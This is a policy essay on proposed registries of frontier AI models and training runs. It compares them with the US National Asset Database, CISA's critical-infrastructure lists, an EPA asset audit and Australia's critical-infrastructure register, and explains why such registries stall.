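# Registries of frontier AI training runs and deployed AI systems, and why they stall

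## What a registry of AI training runs or systems would contain

A registry is an official list that somebody keeps up to date, with entries that others have a duty, or at least a reason, to file. States keep registries of land, companies, vehicles and medical devices. An inventory is a looser list that a central body compiles at a given time, often through a data call (a request to agencies, states or companies to report what they hold). Governments that want to oversee advanced AI need a registry or an inventory of the large models that companies are training and of the AI systems already in use. Most governments have no complete list of these models or systems. They also have trouble saying how incomplete their lists are, because coverage (the share of the items that belong on a list that are on it) depends on a total that nobody has counted.

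### From a training run to a product

The models a registry would cover are neural networks, which are in effect very large sets of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the computation, continuous or in stages, that sets those numbers. A program repeatedly passes data through the network, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters to reduce it. Engineers count this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers with decimals, and call the total for a run its training compute. In *AI Model Registries*, a report for the research group Convergence Analysis, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) warn against confusing FLOP with FLOP/s, the speed at which a machine calculates.

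Several rules contain a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The figure that recurs in laws and proposals is 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations per second, would need just under four months to reach it, running without a break. Compute is a convenient criterion for lawmakers because a run of this size takes a great deal of specialised hardware, and the developer can calculate its compute from the hardware and the training time. Lawmakers use compute as a proxy for capability, since models with more compute, parameters and training data can generally do more. Several laws define a frontier model, one of the most capable general models of its time, by such a threshold.

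However, McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability halves every eight to nine months. At that pace, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take a tenth as much in about two and a half years, so a model with the same abilities would fall below the threshold.

One run can also lead to several models. After the main run, developers usually fine-tune the network, training it further on a smaller set of examples to change how it behaves. Fine-tuning takes far less compute but can change a model substantially. It turned a text-completing model of OpenAI's GPT-3 line into the conversational ChatGPT. GPT-3 was a family of eight models when OpenAI published it, ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and the set of models under that name later grew to at least fifty. Each model can be used in thousands of deployed systems,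 such as a bank's customer service tool or a program that sorts job applications. A company may also use a model only internally, before or without any public release, which is called internal deployment.

### The case for registering frontier models

*It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, July 2023) starts from the complaint that policymakers knew only what companies chose to disclose about the largest models, and that each company could only guess at what its rivals were building. Gillian Hadfield studies law and technology and had advised OpenAI on policy since 2018. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar was then president of the Carnegie Endowment, the think tank that published the piece. Tim O'Reilly heads a technology publishing company.

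One proposal called for national registries of models with capabilities near or slightly above those of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Developers would have to disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities in confidence to a secure government office, but would not have to hand over the model or the data files. The penalty for false or inadequate disclosure would be, at minimum, removal from the registry. It would be illegal to deploy an unregistered model or buy its services.

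One argument for registration is that scrupulous developers will file, while those who dodge this simple duty will draw closer attention from law enforcement. This works only if officials can tell that someone has dodged it. They can't distinguish a developer who never files, and whom nobody has reason to look for, from the thousands who have nothing to register.

Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, places the same proposal in a longer history. She borrows the term "legibility" from the scholar James Scott, who used it to describe how states mapped plots and imposed surnames so that officials could see whom to tax. She argues that older AI tools were legible enough because identifiable firms built them for narrow purposes and put them into products that regulators already supervised. General-purpose models have no fixed use, their makers guard the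 methods as trade secrets, and a regulator cannot buy one and take it apart like a car. On her account, the threshold marks where the state's knowledge ends, and she doesn't claim that danger starts there. This is a modest basis for a legal duty, and it doesn't require settling the dispute among leading researchers over how dangerous the models are.

### What a developer would file

McKernon and colleagues, with Hadfield among them, worked the idea out in detail. Their example criteria would have left out every model deployed before January 2024. A developer would register a model that met any one of four conditions:

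- at least 10^26 FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a word or a fragment of one);
- at least 10^12 parameters active while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 FLOP, a thousandth of the main threshold, if the training data mainly concern nuclear, chemical or biological hazards, cyberattacks or self-replicating AI, or if the model demonstrably makes work in those areas easier.

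The form itself is longer than the words "basic information" suggest.

| Subject | What the developer reports | Margin or exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Legal name, registration number, address, emergency contact, names of models | Revenue and ownership optional |
| Openness | Licence, and whether outsiders can get the parameters, data or code | None |
| Size | Total parameters and average number active in use | Total accurate to within 10 percent |
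| Compute | FLOP for first training and all later training | Accurate to within 10 percent |
| Training data | Number of tokens and kinds of data | Within 5 percent; no sources or copyright status |
| Architecture | General type, kinds of layers, notable innovations | No exact configuration |
| Hardware | Combined speed of the computing clusters, name of any cloud provider | No locations or detailed equipment lists |
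| Security | Protection of parameters, training data and source code | No mandatory standard at first |
| Tests | Methods and results of tests the developer has run | No particular test required |
| Use and monitoring | Purpose in plain language, what the developer watches for after release | No direct government monitoring at first |

McKernon and colleagues propose that developers register a model before giving the public access. They also considered earlier deadlines, which have precedents. American law requires registration of new drugs before clinical trials and of pesticides before manufacture, and review of a nuclear plant begins at the design stage. They chose public deployment because earlier entries would contain guesses about capabilities and later training, and because many experimental models are never released. They concede that a model can do harm before then, if it is stolen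 or if developers lose control of it during testing, and they expect that governments will eventually need information about models still in development.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly had asked who is *training* the most sophisticated models, but a rule that takes effect at release can identify those developers only after training is over, and it never covers models deployed only internally. These proposals therefore describe a registry of released frontier models. A registry of training runs would have to require developers to file at the start of a run or while it is under way.

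To limit filings, McKernon and colleagues would let one entry cover a family of models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration accepts one registration for drugs that differ only in strength. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the family's best by 20 percent in size, compute or training data, or by a similar margin in a dangerous capability. A version released more than two years after the first registration would need a new family. Developers would confirm or correct their entries twice a year. Because companies would have a reason to put all their models into one family, every member would have to meet the requirements for the most capable one.

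Enforcement would rest mainly on customers. A business that uses a frontier model would have to verify its registration, as an employer checks a worker's right to work, or pay a fine. Developers who failed to register would face fines tied to turnover. Hadfield suggests that software might check a model's status every time a customer's program calls it. If one developer reported a dangerous ability that others had not tested for, the government could quickly stop the models' use by suspending their registrations. Enforcement would be weaker where no one sells the model. Hadfield leaves open whether a company that downloads a freely available model for its own business must check it, and McKernon and colleagues expect the rule to work best between businesses.

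Comparisons with other industries support the general idea of a registry better than they support the design McKernon and colleagues propose, which for now leaves out inspectors. The EU's chemicals law makes companies register any substance they make or import above one tonne a year and supply safety data on it. The US programme for dangerous pathogens keeps a database of laboratories, but inspectors also confirm the entries and officials run background checks on key staff.

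### Seven decisions

Anyone who builds such a list, whether of training runs or of systems in use, has to settle seven matters.

1. The unit of registration is the thing that one entry stands for, and it may be a company (as in New York's register of large AI developers), a training run, a model, a system or a use.
2. The criterion for inclusion, such as a compute threshold or a list of sensitive uses, determines which of those things belong on the list.
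3. The duty to report may fall on the developer, on the organisation that uses the system, or on a compute provider, a company that owns AI chips and rents them out.
4. The registrar needs some way to find those who should file, and under self-notification, where each company decides whether the rule covers it and reports itself, the registrar has little beyond their word.
5. Somebody has to check the entries against other evidence, or else the list records only what the filers chose to write.
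6. Entries go out of date unless a fixed interval or an event, such as a new version, obliges the filer to revise them.
7. Access can extend to a few officials or to the whole public, and the choice affects both what companies will disclose and who can spot a mistake.

The first two decisions are hard even where nobody is hiding anything. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of registers in Germany, notes that no exhaustive list of AI systems is possible under the European guidelines on what counts as one. If the definition leaves out software that follows fixed rules, a program that scores people for welfare benefits may go unregistered however much harm it can do. Standards also differ on the stages of a system's life they cover. The Dutch standard for such registers permits entries before deployment without requiring them, while the standard of Eurocities, a network of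 European cities, follows a system through seven stages from planned to retired. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) describes two tracks in China, one for algorithmic services, concerned with their social effects, and another for large models, concerned with their technical capabilities. Hadfield would add a register of AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf with little supervision, so that someone with a claim against an agent can find the person or company responsible for it.

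People disagree about how public a registry should be because they disagree about what it is for. The model registry proposals keep almost everything confidential and let the public look up only whether a given model is registered. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), an index of governance measures, includes public searchability in its assessment. Citizens need a public list of systems to contest a welfare office's decision, but officials don't need one to find out how much compute went into an unreleased model.

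### Objections in principle

The most familiar objection is the burden on developers. Filing takes time, and a rule written for a few rich laboratories may later apply to start-ups. McKernon and colleagues answer that developers already have most of the information their form collects, that it sets no safety standard, and that minor versions would not need a full filing. Hadfield thinks filing would do companies some good, because they would have to keep proper records of what they are building. These are fair replies to the concern about developers.

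The 2023 proposal is less convincing about the government's ability to run a registry. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a Stanford policy brief by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023), notes that US federal agencies struggled just to list their own uses of AI, and that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs go to work for government. Cuéllar co-wrote both the brief and the proposal. Hadfield hopes that running a registry would train the experts the government lacks. That could happen with a few dozen entries a year, but an office that started without experts would struggle to tell a vague description of a model's architecture from an honest one.

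Guha and colleagues also doubt the thresholds, because a developer could train several models below the threshold and combine their outputs, and a small model may be dangerous in ways that its size does not indicate. The lower threshold for hazardous subjects partly addresses the second problem. The proposals offer little to prevent deliberate splitting except a promise to revise the criteria.

A registry could also put trade secrets at risk, because it would gather in one place facts that rivals, criminals and foreign states would like to have. McKernon and colleagues recall the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which exposed 22.1 million records. They propose collecting less, which explains the gaps in the right-hand column of the table, and restricting access to approved officials. However, restricted access would prevent outside researchers from checking and correcting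 entries. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, the longer law review article behind the brief, that registration may narrow the gap in knowledge between companies and the state but still undermine independent evaluation.

Registration also attracts suspicion as a first step towards licensing, which would require developers to get approval before acting. McKernon and colleagues deny that they intend a "foot in the door" for excessive regulation, and say that any later rules should wait for evidence. But they also say a registry would make licensing, restricted access and mandatory off-switches possible, and the 2023 proposal describes registration as a foundation for licensing where policymakers see the need. The ban on unregistered models strengthens the suspicion. A developer could enter the market without approval, but a government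 that could suspend its registration could also remove it from the market, which is much of what a licensing authority does.

A registry without that ban would be easier to defend on this point. Guha and colleagues see a use for lightweight registration alongside incident reporting, because a regulator who learns of a fault in one model could look up which others might share it. But a registry without the ban would lose the main sanction in the Hadfield and McKernon proposals, and would depend on fines or on the goodwill of the companies that file.

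## The US National Asset Database and the lists that replaced it

The United States has kept several large national lists that depend mostly on voluntary cooperation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, federal officials wanted to know which power plants, refineries, bridges and hospitals most needed protection. Private companies own most of this infrastructure, and no government office had a complete list of it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which Congress created in 2002, began compiling one in 2003 and later called it the National Asset Database. Owners had no legal duty to contribute, and most of the entries came from state governments.

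Federal law defines "critical infrastructure" as systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. The Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General followed work on the database through 2005 and published its findings in *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006).

### Two requests to the states

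DHS staff chose the first 160 sites themselves, as part of a plan to protect the country during the invasion of Iraq. They looked for places where an attack could kill many people or do catastrophic economic damage, and the secretary asked governors to guard them. When Congress pressed for a ranked list, the staff expanded their list to 1,849 sites. It grew much faster once the department turned to the states for more sites.

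| Period | Who chose the entries | Instructions | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2003 | DHS staff | Sites where an attack would have national consequences | 160 |
| Later in 2003 | DHS staff | Sites in selected sectors that needed more protection | 1,849 |
| 2003 to February 2004 | States and local governments, for the DHS grants office | Any system or asset whose loss would be catastrophic | 28,368, including the earlier lists |
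| July 2004 to July 2005 | States and territories, for the Office of Infrastructure Protection | Thresholds for many sectors, plus anything a state thought important | 48,701 more |

The last two rows add up to the 77,069 entries the inspectors counted in January 2006. An appendix to their report calculates the same total differently, with 44,855 new entries from the second call after the removal of 3,846 duplicates.

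The Office for Domestic Preparedness, which managed most of the department's grants to states, made the first data call and gave minimal guidance. Officials at the Office of Infrastructure Protection, which ran the database, later told the inspectors that they had little faith in the resulting entries and did not know what criteria the grants office had used. The grants office produced evidence that both offices had prepared the criteria.

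The guidelines for the second call were far more specific. DHS asked for refineries that could process more than 225,000 barrels a day, office buildings taller than 500 feet and water systems serving more than a million people. Other categories, such as "major airports", had no size threshold. One threshold for farms was 50,001 bushels of crops, which a few hundred acres of corn can yield in a season. DHS kept the criteria general so that states would submit whatever they considered important, and the Office of Infrastructure Protection put every submission into the database.

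The department had also underestimated the work. It wanted 17 pieces of information on each asset by October 1, 2004, but only 2 of 56 states and territories met that deadline. Some states had no database of their own, and others had laws that barred them from sharing information about private property. DHS hired a contractor to clean up the submissions and add missing information. Officials estimated that the average record the contractor researched lacked about seven of the 17 items.

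### Petting zoos and missing banks

The finished database contained 2,029 entries for dams and 178 for nuclear power plants. It also contained 1,305 casinos, 718 mortuaries, an insect zoo, a bourbon festival, a kangaroo conservation centre and Old MacDonald's petting zoo. The first call brought in a beach at the end of a street, and the second, although it set thresholds, brought in an ice cream parlour, a tackle shop and a casket company. Only 399 of the 3,773 malls exceeded the department's criterion of one million square feet.

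Some of these entries are less absurd than they sound. In *Critical Infrastructure*, a Congressional Research Service report, Moteff (2007) notes that the Mule Day Parade in Columbia, Tennessee, draws over 200,000 spectators in a week, according to the city. A local official who listed it had reason to worry about an attack there, but the parade does not belong on a list of assets whose loss would debilitate the United States.

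The differences between states are harder to excuse. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state and about 50 percent more than New York. California had 3,212, fewer than Nebraska, and Vermont had 70. Indiana accounted for 65 percent of the country's public health entries, including 417 nursing homes. Virginia listed 2,126 schools, while eight states or territories listed none. California entered the Bay Area rail system as one asset, while New York entered 739 subway stations separately. A registry of AI models would have the same problem if one developer filed a family of models as a single entry and another filed every version.

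The clearer instructions of 2004 did not fix this. Indiana had only 322 entries before the second call and Wisconsin had 517, yet the two states supplied about a third of the new entries from that call. The DHS Office of Inspector General concluded that the variation came more from differences in reporting than from differences in risk.

The database also lacked assets that one would expect to be among the most important. New York, the centre of American finance, accounted for 2 percent of the banking and finance entries, ranking between North Dakota and Missouri. Florida left out its schools, although they serve as hurricane shelters. State officials told the inspectors that they preferred a short, accurate list but worried that they had submitted too few assets.

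The database listed 11,018 entries as nationally significant and 32,631 as not. The significance of the remaining 33,419 was still undetermined. The inspectors recommended that the department review the out-of-place assets and decide which to keep.

### The department's defence

George Foresman, the under secretary responsible for the database, rejected the premise of that recommendation. In his written reply, which Moteff quotes, he described the database as a national inventory, the "universe" from which officials would draw various lists of critical assets. Robert Stephan, the assistant secretary for infrastructure protection, compared it to a phone book. He said the department had a separate list of about 600 assets it considered critical to the nation, and that this list included no petting zoos. By July 2007 the department put the number of critical assets at about 2,500.

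This defence has some merit, because organisations that manage risk usually start with an inventory and then pick out what matters most. Moteff also doubts that a few thousand trivial entries must get in an analyst's way, since the department could tag them as less critical. Foresman argued that an asset of no national importance on an ordinary day can become critical in particular circumstances. Stephan asked what would happen if al-Qaeda attacked a dozen convenience stores at once, in which case officials would want to know where the other stores were.

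But an inventory can answer that kind of question only if it is reasonably complete. Moteff compared some of the entries with national totals and found that they matched very poorly.

| Type of asset | Entries in the database | Approximate national total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrol stations | 127 | 167,000 | 0.08 percent |
| Defence industry | 140 | 250,000 firms | 0.06 percent |
| Banking and finance | 669 | 26,600 insured institutions | 2.5 percent |
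| Agriculture and food | 7,542 | 2.1 million farms and food plants | 0.4 percent |

The categories don't match exactly, so the percentages are rough, but no plausible correction would make the coverage good. An official looking for the petrol stations near an attack would almost certainly not find them in the database. DHS also didn't need a record of each station to work out what was critical. Moteff observes that anyone can conclude without such records that losing a single station would barely affect the national fuel supply.

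The database's history also counts against the defence, since it grew out of a list of critical sites. According to one press report that Moteff cites, members of Congress who asked for the list of critical assets received the expanded version, including its questionable entries. Foresman said the database showed the department what states and localities considered important, but many state officials had been surprised to learn that the entries from the first call existed, and one said DHS should delete them all.

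It is also unclear whether the department drew its short list from the large one. Moteff presumes that it did but could not confirm this or establish how the 600 assets related to the earlier 1,849. DHS had tried to rank those 1,849 and found the ranking unreliable. The database had far too many entries for a list of critical assets, yet it was far too incomplete to serve as an inventory. Congress had appropriated $20 million for it for fiscal year 2006.

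### Who might gain from an entry

A popular explanation for the long lists is that states with more infrastructure on record might hope for a larger share of security grants. The first request came from the office that managed those grants. An entry placed no obligations on the owner and required only paperwork from the state, so states had little reason to leave out doubtful items.

The evidence that states acted on this incentive is weaker than the explanation suggests. The DHS Office of Inspector General reported evidence that states, localities or agencies submitted assets for reasons other than how critical they were, but it did not say that the reason was money. Its inspectors visited officials in nine states, which did not include Indiana or Wisconsin. The states themselves said they had shown too much restraint, which suggests the opposite of padding their lists. Vague criteria and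 a promise to accept everything could have produced much of the excess even if states were not seeking more money.

Listing many assets also did little to help a state win grants. In the 2005 fiscal year the department's grant managers made little use of the database, because they did not know it well or did not trust it. Only one grant programme relied on it directly, using the early list of 1,849 sites. The managers used the database more in 2006, though not exclusively, and Foresman wrote that its data supported decisions on allocating money. New York State had the third-highest number of entries in the country, yet CBS News' *Insects, Kangaroos Make Terror List* reports that the department announced in May 2006 that it would cut security grants to New York and Washington by 40 percent. Moteff found that the grants office had evaluated over 120,000 assets that year, far more than the database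 contained, and inferred that the office worked largely independently of the database.

When states filed, they could not have known that their entries would have little effect on funding. An incentive to over-report can exist as long as filers think entries might count. A registrar who wants an accurate list has to check entries or penalize bad ones. DHS did some checking, but mostly of addresses and formats rather than of whether an asset belonged on the list.

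The other difficulty was that nobody had both the knowledge and the duty to report. Owners knew their own plants and networks but did not have to report them. State officials received the request but often lacked records of private infrastructure and could not judge which assets mattered to the whole country. DHS set the criteria without knowing the facilities. In May 2005 it tried asking the federal agencies that oversee each sector for their 100 most important assets. By January 2006 three sectors had not replied, and the department had added only five such lists to the database. Requiring AI developers to report their own training runs would at least place the duty on those who have the information.

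### Secrecy for volunteers

Congress had anticipated that companies would hesitate to describe their weak points to the government, so the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protected information that they submitted voluntarily. Its best-known provision exempts such information from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request federal records. DHS ran the scheme as the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information Program.

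The programme addressed a worry that companies had raised with officials, that information they gave for security purposes could expose them to competitors or to legal scrutiny. Even with this protection, the inspectors found that finance, telecommunications and defence companies were less forthcoming than others. The nuclear and chemical industries did respond to requests for data, and the inspectors noted that both sectors had significant government oversight.

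This pattern suggests that secrecy removed one reason for companies to refuse but gave them little reason to take part. Firms already under close supervision had less to lose by cooperating. The department asked the others to trust it with sensitive facts for no clear benefit, and many stayed away, as the 140 defence entries show. The proposed AI model registries would combine secrecy with a duty to file.

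### A ranked list that few states update

DHS had told its inspectors that a single definitive list of priorities was "neither possible nor useful", but in 2007 Congress passed the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, which requires the department to keep one. This prioritised list covers assets whose loss would cause national or regional catastrophe, and it draws on a national database that the Act also requires. The law still lets the database cover assets that are vital only to one state or local government. The department must report to Congress every year on any significant problems in compiling the database or the list.

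The ranked list comes from the National Critical Infrastructure Prioritization Program, which DHS began in 2006. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), a part of DHS that Congress established in 2018, now runs it. State homeland security offices nominate assets each year, and CISA decides which to accept. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, describes the procedure in *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022). CISA assesses the deaths, economic loss, length of mass evacuation and damage to national security that could result from losing an asset. Level 1 is for assets whose loss could do harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the September 11 attacks, and an asset must meet the minimum threshold for at least two of the four criteria to qualify. The great majority of accepted entries are in Level 2.

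The criteria were therefore much stricter than those of the old database. In 2009 DHS made consequences the only basis for inclusion, but in 2013 GAO found that it had neither validated this approach nor worked out its effects. DHS then commissioned an outside review.

Stricter criteria kept out entries such as petting zoos, but participation fell. According to GAO, no more than 14 of the 56 states and territories submitted nominations or updates in any fiscal year from 2017 to 2021. California, Louisiana and Nevada did so in four of those five years, New York only in 2021, and Florida and Illinois only in 2017. An entry can remain on the list for years without anyone in the state confirming that the facility still exists.

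The list still informs the award of federal preparedness grants, so the supposed motive for over-reporting remained. But nominations had become much harder to get approved. SC Media, a cybersecurity news outlet, reported that CISA added just 38 assets between 2018 and 2021, five of them at the top level, and rejected hundreds of others. DHS also uses population and other data to divide up the main grants, so an extra asset may not have seemed worth nominating.

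Many of the people the list was meant to help saw little use in it. GAO interviewed 12 CISA officials and 10 infrastructure stakeholders from outside the agency, and nine of the officials and all of the stakeholders questioned the list's relevance or usefulness. GAO cautions that its interviews do not represent the whole country. The list's thresholds suited the destruction of one large site, but many respondents worried more about cyberattacks that hit many smaller targets at once. Representatives of the water sector generally disregarded the list and said it had been no help before a major hurricane in 2017. It could include a large hospital but omit the water system without which the hospital would have to evacuate.

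CISA responded by sending its next request to every state and territory and holding calls to explain why participation mattered. It planned to let states confirm that none of their listed assets had gone offline, a sensible way to keep entries current with little effort. It also reviewed the thresholds, decided by March 2024 that they were appropriate, and added cyberattacks to the scenarios that states can use for nominations in fiscal year 2025. GAO accepted these steps and closed both recommendations. GAO's account of these steps does not include a new count of participating states, so it is unclear whether more states responded.

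### From sites to functions and companies

The complaint about the hospital was really about the unit of registration, since a list of separate sites does not show how they depend on one another. In 2019 CISA published a list of 55 "national critical functions", such as supplying water and distributing electricity, and began breaking each one down into the systems and facilities that support it. This shows dependence better than a list of sites does, but it makes a poor registry because no one owns a function. Most of the people GAO asked about the project were not involved in it, had not heard of it or did not understand its goals.

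Another approach is to list companies. A 2013 executive order on cybersecurity required DHS to identify each year the infrastructure entities where a cyber incident could have catastrophic effects. Officials call this the "Section 9" list. CISA (2023) published recommendations from its outside advisers, who stressed the shortcomings of that process and wanted any new list of "systemically important entities" to replace the Section 9 list rather than add to it.

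Such a list is of limited use if being on it has no consequences. In November 2021 CISA's director, Jen Easterly, hoped that Congress would legislate. She acknowledged that without a law the agency could not reward important companies for meeting security standards or penalise those that fell short (ExecutiveGov, 2021). In July 2022 the House Rules Committee (2022) posted an amendment proposing a statutory register. The secretary of homeland security would designate the entities, notify each within 30 days with an explanation, and keep the register up to date. This would have come closer to the mandatory registers of Europe and Australia.

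The White House eventually mandated the list instead, in National Security Memorandum 22 of 2024. According to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New White House Policy Previews Increased Cybersecurity Oversight and Regulation*, the memorandum directs CISA to identify entities whose disruption would cause "nationally significant and cascading" harm to security, the economy or public health. CISA must work with the federal agencies responsible for each sector, and the list will not be public.

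Under this design the government chooses who belongs on the list, so companies and states don't have to come forward, but other agencies must finish their work first. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities*, the sector agencies would submit draft risk plans by the end of October 2024, and CISA would use them for a first assessment across all sectors and then produce the list. CISA's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* states that the agency had begun the work. It is unclear whether CISA completed the list in 2025 or 2026, and outsiders may be unable to tell because the list is confidential. Confidentiality is easy to justify for a list that would interest an attacker, but it leaves the public with only the agency's word that the list exists and is any good.

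### The EPA's list of its own systems

A case from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) suggests that the distance between Washington, the states and private owners only partly explains these troubles. Since 2015 federal agencies have had a programme for identifying their "high-value assets", the information systems whose loss or corruption would seriously harm their work. The EPA owns its systems, employs people who know what is in them, and has an inventory of 116 systems.

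The agency designated 34 of these as high-value assets in 2017 and three in 2024. The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the EPA's Management of its High-Value Asset Program* (August 2026) examined six systems that were not on the list and concluded that three should have been. Two hold confidential business information on pesticides and other chemicals. Their owner agreed they belonged on the list and said they also contained information about chemicals managed by the Department of War. The third holds records on the investigation and cleanup of contaminated land. The office that runs it disagreed with the audit's conclusion because the system no longer supported critical functions.

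The auditors picked the six systems deliberately, because their contents matched goals in the agency's strategic plan, so the result does not show that half of all the EPA's unlisted systems should be listed. The auditors also treated that match as evidence of value, but the EPA has since stopped using the plan. Under the White House budget office's rules, an agency "may" designate a system that fits one of the categories, which leaves some room for judgement. The finding is strongest for the pesticide and chemicals systems, because the person responsible conceded the mistake.

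Each year, system owners fill in a questionnaire from DHS, and a central office at the EPA reviews the answers and reports the final list. The audit found that owners identified 12 high-value assets in fiscal year 2022, but the office reported five. Nobody had recorded why the office dropped the other seven, so the auditors could not reconstruct the decisions. The office had a process of follow-up conversations with owners, but no written procedures. The central office decided what went on the list, although the owners knew the systems better. Agencies use much the same arrangement to list their own AI systems.

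Incentives may also have played a part, although the auditors do not allege it. A place on this list commits an agency to security assessments on a schedule that DHS sets, plans to fix whatever the assessors find, and reports on anything left unfixed. An agency that wants less of this work has a reason to keep its list short. Listing also brings no grant, so agencies lack the reason that states hoping for money have to make their lists long.

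The EPA agreed with the findings. By June 30, 2026, it had written procedures that require records of why each system is or isn't on the final list. It had also finished re-evaluating the three disputed systems by June 17, after missing two earlier dates, but the agency's decisions about them aren't in the audit.

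## Critical-infrastructure registers backed by law in Europe and Australia

Australia also began with voluntary cooperation. According to a 2022 audit by the Australian National Audit Office, the government set up a network in 2003 for exchanging information with infrastructure companies, and in its 2015 strategy it still preferred partnership to regulation. The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act, in force since July 2018, made part of this cooperation compulsory by requiring owners and operators to enter their assets in a federal register. In December 2022 the European Union adopted two directives that require every member state to list the organisations that provide essential services. The American lists had depended on state officials to describe facilities that other people owned and ran. The Australian law puts the duty on owners and operators, while the European directives put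 it on governments, which can pass some of it on to companies.

### Who files in Australia

In 2018 the Australian government worried mainly that foreign involvement in infrastructure could lead to espionage, sabotage or coercion, so it wanted to know who controlled each asset as well as where it was. Ownership was the main reason for Australia's register, whereas McKernon and colleagues would make ownership details optional in their AI model registry.

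Operators and owners file separately. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Registering a Critical Infrastructure Asset* (2025), the operator, or "responsible entity", must supply the asset's location and the area it serves, the company's name, head office and country of incorporation, and the full name and citizenship of its chief executive. The operator must also describe the arrangements for running the asset and for keeping certain kinds of data.

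An owner must file if it holds at least 10 percent of the asset, alone or with associates, or if its interest lets it influence or control the asset. A veto or the right to appoint a board member can count as such influence or control. When the law was new, the trade publication Resources Review explained that owners must also name other entities that can influence or control them, which helps officials trace control through layers of companies.

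The first filings were due on 11 January 2019, six months after the Act took effect. The *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (Cyber Policy Portal, 2018) gives a company 30 days to register after it becomes subject to the duty, or until any grace period ends if that is later. Companies also have 30 days to report changes. The maximum penalty for failing to file was 50 penalty units, then worth 10,500 Australian dollars, a very small sum for a port operator.

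The unit of registration is the asset, and the department explains what counts as a single asset. A nationwide telecommunications network is one asset because its parts work together to provide one service, but a gas pipeline and the storage facility it works with are two assets if each meets the legal definition. American states had no such rule for counting their rail and subway entries.

The Act forbids officials to publish the register, though they may share information from it with state governments in specific circumstances. The department suggests that operators of dispersed networks identify the components whose loss would shut down the whole asset. A public list of those components would help a saboteur, but because the register is secret, the department has to find any assets missing from it itself. ANAO found that two security controls on the department's classified network and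 infrastructure systems fell short of government requirements, which raised the risk of unauthorised access.

### A compulsory register with voluntary habits

At the time of the audit, the register held 168 assets in four sectors: electricity, gas, water and ports. In the 2020–21 financial year, the department received 223 notifications under the Act, of which 11 were new and 212 reported changes, an average of more than one change per asset. Most American states sent no updates to the federal priority list in the same period. The Australian duty seems to have worked well in keeping existing entries current.

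In April 2019, after the grace period, the department started checking what companies had submitted and sorted the assets into five compliance categories, but it finished the work for only one category. ANAO concluded that the department had not measured whether full compliance had been achieved, because it had never confirmed that every company covered by the law was complying. Even a finished check would have been better at finding poor entries than missing ones, because it started from the entries companies had submitted.

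The department had also approved none of its 13 draft procedures for using its powers under the Act. Staff worked from the drafts, some of which still contained drafting comments. By the time of the audit, the department had not sought an injunction, a civil penalty or a prosecution. Although the register is compulsory, the department's compliance strategy described its vision as "one of voluntary compliance by owners and operators".

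The same department ran a security regime for telecommunications companies, also dating from 2018, that required them to report planned changes to their networks rather than register assets. Officials met some of the companies in 2020 and found that a few did not know about some or all of their obligations. One carrier never replied, and the department told the auditors that it had not pursued such cases further because of limited resources and other priorities. These were licensed or well-known businesses in a sector the government already watched. A small AI developer that trains a large model on rented chips would be much harder to notice.

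### Ten times as many assets

In December 2021 Parliament extended the Act from four classes of asset to 22, across 11 sectors that now included food, hospitals, data storage and space technology. The department expected the register to grow tenfold, to roughly 1,700 assets. *Reminder critical infrastructure registration due this week*, by the law firm HWL Ebsworth, gives 8 October 2022 as the deadline for many of the new classes. It is unclear whether the register reached the expected size.

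An asset can also be critical under the Act without having to be registered. Guidance from the Department of Home Affairs exempts banks, insurers, pension funds, universities, airlines, airports and defence assets, some of which already report under other federal rules. The gap for ports and water systems looks less deliberate. They have to register only if they counted as critical before December 2021. In 2024 the department drafted rules to include the ones added later, but its November 2025 guidance still listed only the earlier ones.

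The department accepted all of ANAO's recommendations and issued a new enforcement strategy in April 2022. The law firm Mallesons' *First CIRMP annual reports under the SOCI Act* noted that the regulator would take a firmer line from the 2024–25 financial year. Many people subject to the Act had still not noticed a change when Jill Slay, whom the government appointed to review the law, consulted more than 600 people between November 2025 and January 2026. Slay's (2026) *Independent Review of the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* reports that an overwhelming majority of those who answered a question about penalties thought them ineffective. Common comments included "what penalties?" and "easier to pay a fine than comply".

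Slay also asked whether the obligations were clear. Of 230 respondents, 118 said no, and 177 of 217 had experienced problems with the definitions. These figures need some care because many answers came from energy companies and government bodies, and respondents were judging the whole Act, which also imposes heavier duties such as risk management programmes. People who attend a consultation already know the law exists, so we can learn little from them about companies that have never heard of it. Slay does credit the Act with making assets more visible to the government. She ranks the Australian framework among the two most mature in the world and describes its enforcement as active, which is hard to reconcile with her finding of a "weak enforcement posture".

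Some of the gaps she describes come from the Act's definitions and would remain even if every company complied. The Act covers electricity generators above 30 megawatts. A company that uses software to control thousands of small generators or batteries as a "virtual power plant" has no obligations, even if their combined output exceeds that threshold. Government departments complained that companies can avoid duties because the Act covers only parts of a corporate group. Companies could use the same kind of splitting to avoid compute thresholds for AI models.

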